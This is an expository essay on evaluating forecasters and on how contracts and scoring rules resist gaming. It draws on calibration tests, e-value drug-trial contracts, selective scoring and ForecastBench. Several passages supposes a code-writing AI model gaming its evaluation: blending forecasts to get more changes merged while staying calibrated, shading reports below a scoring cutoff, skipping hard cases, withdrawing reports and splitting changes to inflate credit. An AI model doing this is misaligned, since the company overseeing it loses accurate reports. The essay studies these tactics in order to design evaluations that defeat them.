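1. If the agent could see nature's choice first, it would report the true probabilities and pass at least 95% of the time. This holds even if nature picks at random among several processes, because the mixture is itself a process with its own true probabilities.
2. By the minimax theorem, moving second gives no advantage in such a game if both sides can randomize.
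3. The agent therefore has a randomized strategy that passes about 95% of the time against every process, without knowing which one it faces.

Later work ruled out several apparent ways around this result. In 2008 Olszewski and Sandroni extended it to tests with no fixed end date, and Eran Shmaya extended it to tests that use an infinite record. Choosing a test at random and keeping it secret doesn't help either if the agent knows how the tester chooses.

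The minimax argument proves that a winning strategy exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. Olszewski and Sandroni cite a test by Lance Fortnow and Vohra that takes a great deal of computation to manipulate, so an agent with limited computing power might still fail it.

The theorem does not apply to a pass mark on the Brier score, but only because such a mark can fail honest agents. If the mark is 0.22 and the outcomes are fair coin tosses, an agent that correctly reports 0.5 scores 0.25 and fails. The company can use such a mark only if it already knows roughly how predictable the outcomes are.

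### Tests that an uninformed agent can fail

The company can do better if it can rule out some processes in advance. Suppose it knows that the changes in a batch are independent and all have the same probability of being sound, but doesn't know that probability. It asks the agent for the probability, then passes the agent if the share of sound changes among the next 1,000 is within 0.05 of the answer. An agent that knows the probability passes more than 99% of the time. If every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, an agent that guesses passes about 10% of the time.

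The minimax argument fails here because a mixture of permitted processes may not be permitted. If the probability is either 0.2 or 0.8 and the agent doesn't know which, it should revise its reports as outcomes arrive, but this test allows only one answer. Sandroni and Shmaya studied a larger class that includes such mixtures, the *exchangeable* processes, in which the order of outcomes carries no information. For this class, an uninformed agent can again manipulate every finite test that reliably passes informed agents. Sandroni and Shmaya constructed a test that an uninformed agent can't manipulate, but it needs an infinite record.

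A second approach is to compare two agents. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On comparison of expert*, describe a test by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein based on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability one agent's forecasts gave to the whole record divided by the probability the other agent's forecasts gave. The logarithm of this ratio is the difference between the agents' total log scores. If one agent knows the true process, either the test identifies that agent or the other agent's forecasts are close to the true probabilities.

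For example, suppose half of all changes have a 0.9 chance of being sound and half have a 0.5 chance. One agent can tell them apart, and the other reports 0.7 every time. After 100 changes, the informed agent will typically have assigned the actual outcomes a probability about 26,000 times higher than the other agent did.

Comparing two agents can't show that the better one is good, since both may be ignorant. Kavaler and Smorodinsky also show that if a test never ranks the wrong agent higher when one of them is right, it must sometimes be inconclusive. It can always identify the right agent only if the two agents' forecasts differ so much that an infinite record would be certain to rule one of them out.

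The remaining approach is to ask the agent for more than the forecasts it ends up making. Olszewski and Sandroni require a complete theory in advance, including what the agent would predict after histories that never occur. Their test uses a fixed list of outcome sequences, chosen so that every possible finite record begins at least one of them. Around each sequence, the test marks a small set of similar sequences. The sets are small enough that the agent's theory assigns them very little total probability. The agent fails if the actual outcomes fall in any of these sets.

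A true theory will almost never fail the test. An agent that picks its theory at random will fail on some sequences, because the marked sets for different theories surround the same listed sequences and so overlap. But those sequences may be extremely improbable. Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that an uninformed agent is likely to fail their test, and they don't confidently recommend using it.

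### Passing a calibration test while misleading the company

An informed agent can exploit a calibration test in a different way. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) studies an expert who knows the true probabilities and benefits from some of the decisions people base on the forecasts. The decision-maker trusts the forecasts as long as the expert passes a calibration test, and the expert faces a large penalty for failing.

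In their weather example, the chance of rain is 80% after a rainy day and 20% after a dry day. The expert can pass by reporting 60% and 40%, if the true chance is 80% on two-thirds of the days with a 60% forecast and 20% on the rest. For the 40% forecasts, the true chance must be 80% on one-third of the days and 20% on the rest. Reports of 100% and 0% would fail.

Jain and Perchet prove that, for outcomes whose statistical pattern is stable over time, this kind of blending is the only way an expert can misreport and still pass the test. In the long run, each report must equal the average true probability of the cases that receive it. The expert can therefore make the forecasts less informative but not more extreme than the true probabilities.

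Blending can still do serious damage. Suppose that half of a model's code changes have a 0.9 chance of being sound, half have a 0.5 chance, and the company merges everything rated 0.8 or higher. An honest model gets 50 of every 100 changes merged. A model can get about 67 merged by reporting 0.8 for all the 0.9 changes and a third of the 0.5 changes. The changes it rates 0.8 have an average chance of 0.8 of being sound, so the model is perfectly calibrated. It can't get more merged without failing the test in the long run.

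If a sound merged change saves an hour and a faulty one wastes four, honest reports save the company 25 hours per 100 changes, while the blended reports save none. A proper score would at least penalize the blended reports, because blending raises the average Brier score from 0.17 to 0.19. Whether that penalty deters the model depends on how much it gains from a merge.

Jain and Perchet also describe a financial platform whose true forecasts are always 5% or 95%. The platform gains from a reputation for precision, but vague forecasts keep users on the site longer. For some values of these two benefits, the platform does best among calibrated strategies by reporting 15% and 85%. An uninformed platform can also pass the calibration test, but it has less power to steer its users. If the market follows a stable pattern that the platform doesn't know, the platform can guarantee itself roughly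 what it would earn by always reporting the base rate.

### From tests to contracts

A test evaluates whoever takes it, but a contract can also influence who takes part, because an agent that expects to lose money will stay away.

Contracts can deter uninformed forecasters only under certain conditions. In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) consider contracts that pay according to a report and an outcome. If experts have knowledge but can't acquire more, every charlatan would also accept any contract that every expert would accept. The company offering the contract can do better if experts can investigate and charlatans can't.

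Suppose everyone knows that a change has either a 3/4 or a 1/4 chance of being sound. An expert can run a pilot test that points to the correct probability 3/4 of the time. The company offers $45 to anyone who names the less likely outcome, sound or faulty, and charges them $100 if that outcome occurs. A charlatan who thinks both outcomes are equally likely expects to lose $5. An expert with the same initial belief can run the pilot test, which cuts the chance of paying the penalty from 50% to 37.5%, and expects to gain $7.50 minus the cost of the test. But an overconfident charlatan would still accept. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter every charlatan.

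### When a worthless drug is worth testing

Drug regulators face a similar problem, except that the agent submits a product and must pay for its trial. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a trial costs $10 million. An effective drug has an 80% chance of passing, and a worthless one has a 5% chance.

If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is worthless expects to receive 0.05 × $100 million = $5 million, which is less than the $10 million cost of the trial, so it won't run one. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to receive $50 million, a profit of $40 million after paying for the trial. The larger prize therefore attracts companies with worthless drugs, even though the test's error rates are the same. If worthless drugs are 20 times as common as effective ones and companies test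 them all, 56% of approved drugs will be worthless.

The regulator could make the test stricter. A worthless drug stops being profitable when its chance of passing falls below the cost divided by the prize, which is 1% here.

Bates and colleagues applied this calculation to three simplified versions of the rules of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA), assuming that the final trials cost $50 million. The last three columns show the expected profit from testing a placebo:

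| Evidence required | Placebo's chance of approval | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| One trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| At least one success in two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

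The usual standard of two successful trials deters companies from submitting placebos, except when the prize is enormous. The third rule is looser than normal FDA practice, although the agency did approve the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for doubtful drugs. It also assumes that the company knows its drug is worthless, which is rarely true.

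In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) model companies that also choose how many patients to enroll. A loose threshold attracts weak products, but a strict one can keep out effective drugs with small markets, such as treatments for rare diseases. Using data on three categories of drugs, they found that the common 5% threshold suits products with about the median revenue.

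### Capping the reward with an e-value

The regulator can let the permitted reward grow with the evidence instead of setting one threshold for every drug. Bates and colleagues measure evidence with an *e-value*, a statistic that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the drug doesn't work. Ramdas and Wang note in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (2025) that the name is only about five years old, although statisticians have used such quantities for much longer.

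A pass-or-fail test with a 5% false-positive rate gives a simple e-value, 20 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Its expected value for a worthless drug is 0.05 × 20 = 1. A likelihood ratio is also an e-value. If P₁(z) is the probability of trial result z when the drug works as claimed, and P₀(z) is its probability when the drug doesn't work, the expected value of P₁(z)/P₀(z) for a worthless drug is

Σ P₀(z) × P₁(z)/P₀(z) = Σ P₁(z) = 1.

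The regulator then caps the company's reward at the entry cost times the e-value. With a $10 million trial and the 5% test, a company that passes may earn up to $200 million. A company with a worthless drug can expect at most 0.05 × $200 million = $10 million, which only covers the trial. A company whose drug is effective and has an 80% chance of passing can expect up to $160 million.

The same reasoning works for any e-value E and entry cost C. The expected reward for a worthless product is at most C times the expected value of E, and therefore at most C. Bates and colleagues also prove that, conversely, every reward rule that removes the profit from worthless products is C times an e-value. If a rule leaves some profit and enough worthless products enter, the regulator does worse than by approving nothing.

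The regulator doesn't need to know how much approval is worth to each company, because it can let each one choose its own e-value before the trial. A company with a $1 billion market does best by choosing a test that a worthless drug would pass 1% of the time, because passing gives an e-value of 100, which allows the company to earn the full $1 billion. A company with a $100 million market would choose a 10% test.

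### Menus of tests as scoring rules

Companies are usually unsure whether their products work. Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025), in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, show how a regulator can discover what they believe by offering several combinations of test, entry cost and reward. Suppose there are two contracts, each with a reward of $100 million:

- The lenient contract costs $36 million to enter. An effective product passes 80% of the time and a worthless one 5%.
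- The strict contract costs $20 million. An effective product passes 56% of the time and a worthless one 1%.

| Company's belief that its product works | Expected profit, lenient contract | Expected profit, strict contract | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $29 million | $25 million | Lenient |
| 40% | −$1 million | $3 million | Strict |
| 10% | −$23.5 million | −$13.5 million | Neither |

Companies that are confident in their products pay more for the easier test, and those with doubts take the harder test or stay out. The regulator can therefore apply a stricter test to products that are less likely to work, without asking companies to report a probability, which they might misstate.

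If the menu has a separate contract for each belief, it becomes a strictly proper scoring rule. As with the Brier score, the expected profit from each contract is a linear function of the company's belief, in this case about whether the product works. The regulator never observes that outcome directly, so the rule uses the trial result instead.

Shi and colleagues prove that such a menu can cost the regulator almost no more than a single contract, provided the regulator can set the threshold, the reward and the entry cost. If the reward is fixed, the statistical properties of the test limit which beliefs the menu can reveal.

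### Trials that can stop early

A company that watches its results arrive could stop the trial at a lucky moment. An ordinary e-value doesn't protect against this, because its guarantee applies to a trial whose size doesn't depend on the results. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, use an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence that is still an e-value whenever the company stops. They prove that when the company receives its whole reward at the end, a contract deters worthless products under every stopping rule if and only if the reward divided by the entry cost is an e-process.

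Regulators may also want to grant partial rewards during a trial, such as access to a small part of the market, but these are hard to take back if later results are poor. Chugg and colleagues therefore suggest payments at evidence milestones. For a worthless product, the chance that an e-process ever reaches a level a is at most 1/a, so a payment of r at that level costs at most r/a on average. With an entry cost of $10 million, the regulator could allow $10 million when the evidence first reaches 2 and another $100 million when it reaches 20. A worthless product would then earn at most $5 million on average from each payment, for a total no greater than the entry cost.

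This contract assumes a single upfront cost. Bates and colleagues allow a company to pay for each stage separately, but only if the regulator fixes the maximum number of stages in advance.

### What a regulator would need to enforce the contract

The regulator must first be able to limit the reward. The FDA doesn't cap drug prices or profits, so it would either need new powers to do so or could limit how widely a company sells the drug. A company gating a code-writing model has more control, since it can limit how many changes the model merges before a new evaluation.

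The entry cost must also be a real loss to the agent, paid again for every attempt. Otherwise a developer could run many cheap trials and submit the luckiest. If an evaluation costs $10 and approval is worth $10,000, a worthless model must have no more than a 0.1% chance of passing to deter its developer from submitting it. If the test passes worthless models 5% of the time, the company would have to raise the entry cost to $500, for example by charging the developer a nonrefundable fee.

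Finally, the regulator needs trustworthy data and a correct statistical model of a product that doesn't work. Shi and colleagues assume that agents can't alter the results, for example because an outside body verifies the data. If a developer can train its model on the test cases, a worthless model may pass far more than 5% of the time, and a pass no longer has an e-value of 20.

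## Scoring only some of the outcomes

The guarantees for proper scores assume that the evaluator scores every case, whatever the outcome. In practice, people often judge forecasts only after something has gone wrong. In 2009 an earthquake in the Italian city of L'Aquila killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for not warning the public, and sentenced each to six years in prison. In 2015 the Supreme Court in Rome acquitted the scientists but upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

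A forecaster who is scored only when disasters happen gets the best score by always predicting disaster. If r is the reported probability of disaster, the Brier score in those cases is (1 − r)². Reporting 1 gets a perfect score of 0, while honestly reporting 0.01 gets 0.98. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gave the problem its name.

### How selection tilts the best report

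Milder selection has a milder effect. Suppose a company scores every code change that fails but only a random tenth of those that work. A model that gives a change a probability p of failing and reports r then expects a penalty of

p(1 − r)² + 0.1(1 − p)r².

This is lowest at r = p/(p + 0.1(1 − p)). A model that believes 0.05 should therefore report about 0.34.

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, established the general result. Let g(y) be the agent's probability for outcome y, f the distribution it reports, and S a proper score. If the evaluator multiplies the score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome, the agent expects

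Σ g(y) w(y) S(f, y).

The agent can't influence the total W = Σ w(y) g(y), so dividing by W doesn't change its best report. After the division, the formula is the ordinary expected score of an agent with the belief

g\*(y) = w(y) g(y)/W.

Since S is proper, the best report is g\*, the true belief shifted toward more heavily weighted outcomes and rescaled to sum to 1. Dropping a case is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

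If the company knows the weights and none of them is zero, it can correct the bias. In the example, it could count each scored success ten times, which restores the expected score over all changes. If it never scores successes, reweighting can't correct the bias.

### Rankings that reverse

Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger random part. An informed forecaster knew the predictable part. A second forecaster knew only the overall distribution, and an "extremist" had the same information as the first but deliberately added 2.5 to every forecast, where the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1. The table shows their average scores on all the outcomes and on the highest 5%:

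| Forecaster | Squared error, all | Squared error, highest 5% | Log score, all | Log score, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.67 | 2.12 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Overall distribution | 0.99 | 4.30 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist scores by far the worst overall but the best on the extreme cases. This reversal depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When Lerch and colleagues made the random part of the outcomes small enough, the informed forecaster scored best on the extreme cases too.

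They found similar reversals in real forecasts of U.S. economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. One model assumed that the economy's behavior was stable, and a more flexible one let it change over time. For growth in the current quarter, the flexible model had the better average log score, 0.83 compared with 1.04 (lower is better). On the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth, its score was worse, 2.02 compared with 1.63. That is only about eleven quarters, so luck could explain part of the gap. On the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models in the study appeared to forecast inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which is stranger and harder to dismiss as luck.

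Professional forecasters show the same pattern. In a study cited by Lerch and colleagues, Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang found that the economic forecasters in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey who did best on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall.

### AI forecasts of record-breaking weather

In 2026 Zhang and colleagues reported that AI weather models were worse than a physics-based model at predicting record heat, cold and wind. The AI models' forecasts were too mild, and the error was larger when the weather broke the record by more. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such models have a structural difficulty with conditions beyond their training data.

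Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that selection alone could produce this pattern. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is normally distributed around 38°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, so the ideal forecast of the average is 38°C, and the local record is 40°C. On the 16% of such days that break the record, the temperature averages about 41°C, so the ideal forecast looks 3°C too low. On days above 42°C, it looks almost 5°C too low. It looks too low because the evaluator has discarded the cooler days that balanced the hot ones.

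Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared three AI models with HRES, a physics-based model from the European weather center, on the same 2022 weather. HRES generally won when they scored only the records that occurred. The AI models generally did better when the score also covered false alarms. For record heat, the models made very different kinds of errors:

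| Model | Share of records missed | Share of record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |

Scoring only observed records hides false alarms, which are HRES's main weakness. But the AI models do miss records, and someone planning for a heat wave may care more about those misses. One of the alternative scores, a version of squared error that emphasizes extremes, penalizes a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size. A forecaster who reports the true average still does best under this score, but it favors the AI models, which learned to predict averages, over HRES, which simulates one possible course of the weather.

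### Choosing cases before the outcome

An evaluator can safely score a subset of cases if the choice depends only on information that the agent has when it reports. This follows from a theorem given by Waghmare and Ziegel that, under a proper score, the best report in every situation is the distribution of outcomes given what the agent knows. If the company decides in advance to score only changes to its payment code, that decision multiplies the expected score for each change by 1 or 0, regardless of the outcome. Honest reports therefore remain optimal for the payment changes, but the scores don't measure how well the agent reports on other changes. An agent that picks the cases itself can still pick easy ones.

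Even if the outcomes to be scored are chosen before the agent reports, the agent can have a reason to misreport if it can't see what the choice was based on. Suppose a security scanner flags 80% of faulty changes and 10% of sound ones, and the company scores only flagged changes. A model that can't see the flags and gives a change a 0.1 chance of being faulty does best to report 0.47, because its report counts only if the change was flagged. If the company shows the model the flag, 0.47 is its honest belief about a flagged change.

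Evaluators also select by outcome when they group results by what happened. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, describes a supermarket that checks its sales forecasts separately for slow-selling and fast-selling items. If it groups items by actual sales, every item that sold nothing will look over-forecast, because no forecast of average sales can be below zero. Even an item that sells three units a day on average will sell none on about 5% of days. Tichy recommends grouping by the forecast instead and checking whether items with a forecast of three sold three on average.

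Grouping cases by forecast is a sound way to check calibration, but the company shouldn't use the forecast to decide which cases to score. If it scored only changes that the model rated above 0.9, the model could avoid a penalty by reporting 0.89.

### Scores that emphasize extreme outcomes

An evaluator who cares most about extremes can still score every case and put the emphasis inside the score. For an outcome on a numerical scale, the standard starting point is the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS. Let F(z) be the reported probability that the outcome is at most z, and let 1{y ≤ z} be 1 if the actual outcome y is at most z and 0 otherwise. Then

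CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

This adds up the Brier scores for every question of the form "Will the outcome be at most z?" Gneiting and Ranjan's *threshold-weighted* version gives some questions more weight:

∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

The score stays proper because the weight now depends on the question, z, and not on the outcome, y.

For example, a company might score only the changes that caused 100 hours of damage or more. Suppose a model estimates that a change has a 2% chance of causing 200 hours of damage and will otherwise cause at most 10. If it reports this estimate, it scores 0.98² × 100 = 96.04 when the severe damage occurs and 0.02² × 100 = 0.04 when it doesn't, for an expected score of 1.96, where lower is better. An alarmist model that reports a 50% chance of 200 hours scores 25 either way. A review of severe failures alone would rank the alarmist model as better, because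 it scores 25 on them and the other model scores 96.04.

Van Velthoven and colleagues applied this score to AI models that forecast a range of possible outcomes, using local weather records as the thresholds. For heat two days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 scored 21% better than the European center's physics-based ensemble. In the cases where a record was broken, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse. About 99% of its improvement came from cases without a record, where it gave less probability to records that didn't happen. That is a real skill, but it doesn't show that the model predicts actual records better. The results for three of the four AI models also became much less favorable when the researchers used a different data set for the observed weather.

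The log score has an equivalent, the *censored likelihood score*, which Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk proposed in 2011. The evaluator chooses a region of interest A, such as all damage above 100 hours. If P(A) is the reported probability of landing in that region and f(y) is the reported probability (or density) of outcome y, the score is

−ln f(y) if y is in A, and −ln(1 − P(A)) if it isn't.

All outcomes outside the region count as one event, "stayed outside", and the agent has to give that event the right probability. An alternative, the *conditional* likelihood score, is −ln(f(y)/P(A)) inside the region and 0 outside it. It is proper, but it doesn't measure whether the agent gave the region the right probability.

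De Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, illustrate the difference with a box that holds one silver ball, two orange and three blue. Jim wins a car if he draws the silver ball. He thinks the box holds one silver, four orange and one blue. His friend Pam thinks it holds two silver, one orange and three blue. Their expected scores are:

| Forecaster | Ordinary log score | Conditional score for silver | Censored score for silver |
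|---|---|---|---|
| Jim | 1.33 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Pam | 1.13 | 0 | 0.52 |

The ordinary score ranks Pam higher because she is right about the blue balls, which don't matter to Jim. The conditional score rates them equally. Only the censored score rewards Jim for knowing his chance of winning. Holzmann and Klar (2016), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, fix the conditional score by adding a second proper score for whether the outcome lands in the region. De Punder and colleagues instead apply the original score after merging the outcomes outside the region, and they prove that this works for a wide range of strictly proper scores.

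Censoring also helps when an evaluation ends before every outcome is known. Suppose a model predicts when each change will fail, and the company scores those predictions after 60 days. If it left out the changes still working, it would be selecting by outcome. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) applies the censored approach to these predictions. With the log score, a change that fails on day 20 is scored on the probability the model gave to failure on day 20, while a change that is still working is scored on the probability the model gave to it lasting at least 60 days.

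### The cost in statistical power

Emphasizing a region discards information from outside it, which can make it harder to tell two forecasters apart. If one of two forecasts is the true distribution, the most powerful test uses their likelihood ratio, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, and so compares their total ordinary log scores. Lerch and colleagues ran simulations with about five observations in the region. When the region was far out in the tail, tests based on the ordinary log score detected the better forecast much more often than tests based on weighted scores.

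Like the joint score for expected shortfall, weighted scores can even favor the wrong forecaster if no extreme outcome occurs. Lerch and colleagues saw this when they drew 100 outcomes from a distribution with frequent extremes. As they raised the threshold, their tests more often favored the forecast that understated the extremes.

De Punder and colleagues answer part of this objection. The lemma assumes the evaluator wants to identify the better forecast of all outcomes. If the two hypotheses differ only within the region, a test based on the censored likelihood score is the most powerful. The test still needs outcomes in the region, and Waghmare and Ziegel describe a limit that more data doesn't remove. For any distribution, there is another whose expected score is almost as good but whose most extreme outcomes behave quite differently.

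### Reviewing only the incidents

Suppose a model estimates the chance that each of 1,000 code changes will cause an incident. It rates 100 changes at 10%, of which 10 cause incidents, and 900 at 1%, of which 9 do. A second model reports 50% every time. If the company looks up the estimates only after an incident, the first model has an average Brier score of 0.89 and the second has 0.25. Over all 1,000 changes, the first has 0.018 and the second still has 0.25.

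The incident review can still look for causes, but the company should compute the score from estimates it recorded before merging, including those for changes that caused no trouble. If checking all 981 of those changes is too much work, it can check a random tenth and count each one ten times.

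## When the agent picks the test cases

An agent can report honestly on every case it answers and still get a misleading score if it chooses which cases to answer. Suppose a company lists 100 code changes. A model knows that 50 of them are routine and have a 0.95 chance of working, while the other 50 have a 0.5 chance. If it reports honestly on all 100, its expected Brier score is 0.0475 on the routine changes and 0.25 on the others, for an average of 0.149. If it reports only on the routine changes, its expected average is 0.0475.

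The score improves by two-thirds even though the model has no new information. This is consistent with propriety, which compares different reports on the same case, not different sets of cases. The best expected Brier score on a change is p(1 − p), which is lower when the change is more predictable. A worse model that reports 0.80 for every easy change and skips the rest has an expected score of 0.07, less than half the honest model's score on the full list.

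### Why forecasters skip hard questions

Forecasting platforms such as Good Judgment Open and Metaculus let participants choose their questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved that a forecaster who wants a low average Brier score should skip some questions even when they know the exact probability. If their average is 0.16, they should skip every question whose probability is between 0.2 and 0.8, because even an honest report on it has an expected score above 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. A report between 0.4 and 0.6 raises that average whatever happens, because it is more than 0.4 away from both possible outcomes, 0 and 1, and so scores above 0.4², or 0.16.

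Skipping hard questions lowers the forecaster's average, which gives them a reason to skip more. Once the average has fallen to 0.09, the forecaster should skip every question with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. They get the lowest expected average by answering only the easiest question.

Comparing each forecast with the crowd's doesn't solve the problem if the platform averages only over the questions a forecaster answers. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster knows it won't happen. Reporting 0 improves on the crowd's Brier score by only 0.0025. If the forecaster's average improvement is 0.05, sharing what they know would lower that average.

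### Adding up improvements on a baseline

A partial repair is to reward improvement and stop dividing by the number of answers:

1. The company fixes the list of cases and a baseline forecast b for each one, such as the base rate.
2. For each answered case, the agent earns the baseline's score minus its own. For each skipped case, it earns zero.
3. The company adds up these credits, so a higher total is better.

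If an agent believes p, the baseline's expected Brier score is worse than an honest report's by the cost of misreporting b. The expected credit for an honest report is therefore

(p − b)².

This is never negative, so the agent can't expect to gain by skipping a case it could answer honestly. The same holds for every proper score, because misreporting never improves the expected score. Boutilier imposes a similar condition on payments to experts, which he calls weak participation and which requires that an honest expert never expect to lose money by taking part.

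In the example, the base rate is 0.725. Both kinds of change differ from it by 0.225, so each honest report has an expected credit of about 0.051:

| Changes answered | Average Brier score | Total credit |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.149 | 5.06 |
| The 50 easy ones | 0.0475 | 2.53 |
| None | – | 0 |

With a baseline of 0.5, the hard changes would earn nothing, so the model would score the same whether it answered or skipped them. Dividing the total credit by the number of answers would restore the incentive to skip them, because the average credit would be 0.10 for the full list and 0.20 for the easy half.

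### How an agent can still gain by choosing

Before it learns the outcome, the agent must decide whether to answer. Suppose 70% of changes work and the baseline is 0.7. A model with no other information could report 0 for every change and withdraw the report whenever the change works. It would earn 0.49 for each failure and nothing otherwise, or 0.147 per change on average. That is nearly three times what the informed model above earned per change. The company can prevent this by recording every report before the result is known and refusing withdrawals.

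The agent must also have no influence over the baseline. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, a post about forecasting, considers comparing a forecaster's actual Brier score with the score they should expect if their own report r is right, which is r(1 − r). This comparison is not proper, although it seems to allow for difficulty because someone who picks easy questions also expects a good score. An agent that believes 0.9 and reports 0.9 breaks even on average. If it reports 0.7 instead, the baseline becomes 0.21 while its true expected score is 0.13, so it appears to beat expectations by 0.08.

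Crowd baselines have a similar weakness. Sempere and Lawsen point out that a forecaster could use fake accounts to make bad forecasts on the same questions. Even without fake accounts, a crowd baseline can reward copying. Suppose a platform compares each forecaster's score with the average of the others' scores. If two rivals report 0.2 and 0.8, their average Brier score is 0.34 whatever happens, and a newcomer who reports the average of their forecasts, 0.5, gets 0.25. The newcomer beats the baseline by 0.09 without knowing anything about the question. If the platform used the score of the average forecast as its baseline, copying that forecast would give a score of zero.

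An agent that controls the length of the list can inflate its total credit. With a baseline of 0.7 for every change, a model could split one large change into 100 trivial ones, report 0.99 for each, and expect a total of 8.4. The company therefore has to draw up the list itself or use a baseline that reflects how trivial each change is.

Honest answers may also take effort. Suppose a change looks 70% likely to work at a glance, and an hour of reading would show whether the chance is 90% or 50%. The reading raises the expected credit by 0.04, so a model or developer that values the hour at more than that will skip the change. Sempere and Lawsen note that some skipping can be useful, since it directs forecasters to questions where they have more to add. But the company may most need to know about the changes that take longest to assess.

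A pass mark changes the incentives again, because it can reward the model for skipping a change even when an honest report has positive expected credit. Suppose the model needs a total credit of 2 to pass and has 2.05 with one change left. It gives the change a 0.6 chance of working, and the baseline is 0.7. Skipping the change guarantees a pass. An honest report has an expected credit of 0.01, but it loses 0.07 if the change works, so the model would have a 60% chance of ending up below the mark.

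An agent can also gain by skipping a change if it has a stake in whether the change is approved. Suppose approval is worth 0.1 to the agent in the units of the score, and human reviewers approve half of the changes it skips. Skipping is then worth 0.05 on average. If the agent instead honestly reports 0.5, the company will reject the change, and the agent's expected credit against a baseline of 0.7 is only 0.04. Boutilier's *strong participation* condition rules this out by requiring that an honest report be worth at least as much to the expert as staying out and leaving the decision to others.

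### Coverage rules and missing forecasts

The most direct remedy is to require an answer to every question. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark of AI forecasters, comes close. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a model must answer at least 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and the benchmark fills in missing forecasts with 0.5.

A 95% rule alone would leave the agent some room to choose its test cases. In the code example, skipping the five hardest changes would lower the expected average from 0.149 to 0.143. Filling in 0.5 for skipped questions removes this incentive under the Brier score, because each one then scores 0.25, the worst expected score an honest answer can have. This is the same fix as using a baseline of 0.5 and summing over the full list.

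Filling in 0.5 can be harsh, however. Half of ForecastBench's market questions, which come from prediction platforms, have a market price within 0.05 of 0 or 1. A model that misses one of these questions because of a technical fault scores 0.25, whereas copying the price would usually have scored close to zero. Filling in the base rate or the market price would penalize such faults less and still give an informed agent a reason to answer.

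### Adjusting scores for difficulty

Coverage rules can't make scores comparable when forecasters face different questions. ForecastBench publishes a new set of 500 questions every two weeks, so models from different years share few or none. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain that the benchmark therefore replaced ordinary Brier scores with difficulty-adjusted ones. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

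adjusted score = Brier score − question's difficulty + average difficulty.

For market questions on ForecastBench's main leaderboard, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due. The adjusted score is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's, plus a constant. For questions without a market, ForecastBench uses a statistical model that separates each question's difficulty from each forecaster's skill. *An IRT forecasting model* proposes a related method from educational testing, which estimates people's expertise and the features of events together. The adjustment keeps the score proper as long as the agent's report can't affect the difficulty estimate.

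In the Institute's simulations, which Dominus cites, rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores. The baseline also shows how forecasters compare with the market price, which an ordinary average does not. Dominus tested 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price and none did significantly better after he corrected for the number of tests.

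The adjustment still relies on assumptions when forecasters share no questions. GPT-4.5 and the "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier tournaments, had no questions in common, so Bastani and colleagues compared them through other models that shared questions with each. Good Judgment objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that this is an extrapolation and not a head-to-head contest. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but Bastani and colleagues list the same limitation. The issue became more important in July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute used the leaderboard to compare AI models with superforecasters in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

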